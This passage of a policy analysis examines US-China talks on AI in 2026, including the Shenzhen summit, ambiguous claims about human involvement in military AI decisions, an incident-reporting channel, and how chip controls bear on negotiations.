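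Each government also has a reason to keep quiet, because a warning would reveal that its developers had lost control of a system, and perhaps that the system was very good at hacking. The channel will therefore work best for incidents that the other side is likely to discover anyway, and worst for the early warning signs that supporters of talks most want shared.

Trump and Xi also differed on the purpose of the dialogue. In September Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, November 2026). Two days after the announcement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed further talks with Washington but said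 that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI (Xinhua's Japanese service). Kratsios had just rejected "a globalist scheme of control", and the United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI.

This disagreement makes a global treaty unlikely for now, but it needn't prevent a bilateral one. Plan A begins with the United States and China and brings in other countries later. Kratsios's objection to global governance would not clearly apply to a deal that the two governments enforced themselves, though he might well object to its limits.

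### What was agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, with trade, Taiwan, Iran and AI on the agenda. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to use the meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". China's published summary of the September agreement had mentioned neither subject.

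After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A guardrail could be anything from a test before release to a cap on compute, so we can conclude only that neither president objected to the word. On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Still, he was slightly more open to guardrails than he had been in September.

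Bessent reported a more definite agreement the next day, but he described it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in any military decision made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Later in the same interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The second version would permit much more. If a general ordered an attack and then sent out drones that chose their own targets, the drones would comply with the second version because a human had launched the operation. They would break the first if choosing a target counted as a military decision. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used about nuclear weapons in 2024. A human would be involved even if they only pressed a button after an AI system had planned the whole attack.

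The Chinese accounts don't confirm either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. Xinhua mentions neither guardrails nor an agreement on military AI. The foreign ministry's account adds that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in that account.

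Xi's words are consistent with what Bessent reported, and leaders often agree on things that their governments leave out of public summaries. But China has published no promise about military AI that American diplomats could later hold it to. The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the 2024 nuclear commitment from Lima, but it is considerably weaker on paper because both governments put the Lima commitment in writing.

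### The missing November session

The September texts included a promise of another exchange in November, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. She suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to Beijing Daily. By 17 November the governments had not given a date.

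Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may be counting the presidents' conversation, or their officials' discussions around it, as the November exchange. They could also have held a session without publicising it. On the public evidence, though, the summit most likely replaced a separate meeting. If so, the dialogue's only identifiable working session was the one in New York, held before the presidents formally established the dialogue.

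That would be a disappointing start, because two presidents can approve an idea in an hour but can't work out what counts as an AI incident or how to compare safety tests. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. Officials and engineers would need to meet regularly even for that.

### What the record says about timing

The official talks have so far produced two ways of communicating and two promises about how governments use AI, one of which only the American side has reported. No agreement limits how powerful an AI system either country may build.

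| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | Reported only by American officials | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Concern about Chinese misuse of AI | Any next step |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Nothing of importance | The role of AI in warnings and advice |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A return to talks on AI | Nothing of importance | What the talks should achieve |
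| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | The name "super intelligence" | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | General calls for cooperation | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | The guardrails, and what "involved" means |

The United States was able to hold these talks while tightening its chip controls. About two weeks after the Lima statement, the Biden administration announced new limits on chipmaking equipment and advanced memory. In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened controls again, three days before Trump met Xi. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

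This is good evidence against the claim that any new control would end the talks. It is weaker evidence that controls do no harm, because nobody knows what Xi might have offered without them. It also applies only to talks in which China had to give up very little. In a negotiation over binding limits, China would have to give up much more, and its diplomats would probably ask for chips in return. They already complained about American restrictions in Geneva, where the two sides were only exchanging views.

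Supporters of a decisive lead can use this record to argue for patience. After more than two years, early engagement has produced nothing that would slow a Chinese AI company. China attended the talks even as American controls tightened, so Washington lost little by maintaining pressure. They can add that China's one clear written promise concerned nuclear launches, which it had almost no reason to put under AI control anyway. On this view, Washington should keep the channel open for emergencies and hold back any serious offer until China has more reason to accept it.

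Supporters of early talks can fairly reply that Washington has never offered China a mutual limit on development, so China has not had the chance to reject one. In Shenzhen, Trump ruled out strong regulation, while Xi asked for more coordination. The 2024 statement also shows that China will sometimes put a promise about AI in writing when the request is narrow and the benefit is obvious. The two governments then let the formal talks lapse, so much of the lost time was their own fault rather than a sign that the subject was impossible to negotiate.

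Xi's position has not really been tested either. He may support human control in general and still refuse to let American inspectors into a Chinese data centre. Since Trump rejects global rules, Xi can ask for them without having to say what China would accept. An American offer of a specific, mutual limit would take away that advantage, even if China refused it.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. A sensible request for that meeting would be a written definition of a reportable AI incident and the names of the offices that would send and receive alerts. Neither country would have to slow its AI companies or relax a chip control, but each would have to promise to tell its main rival about some of its own failures.
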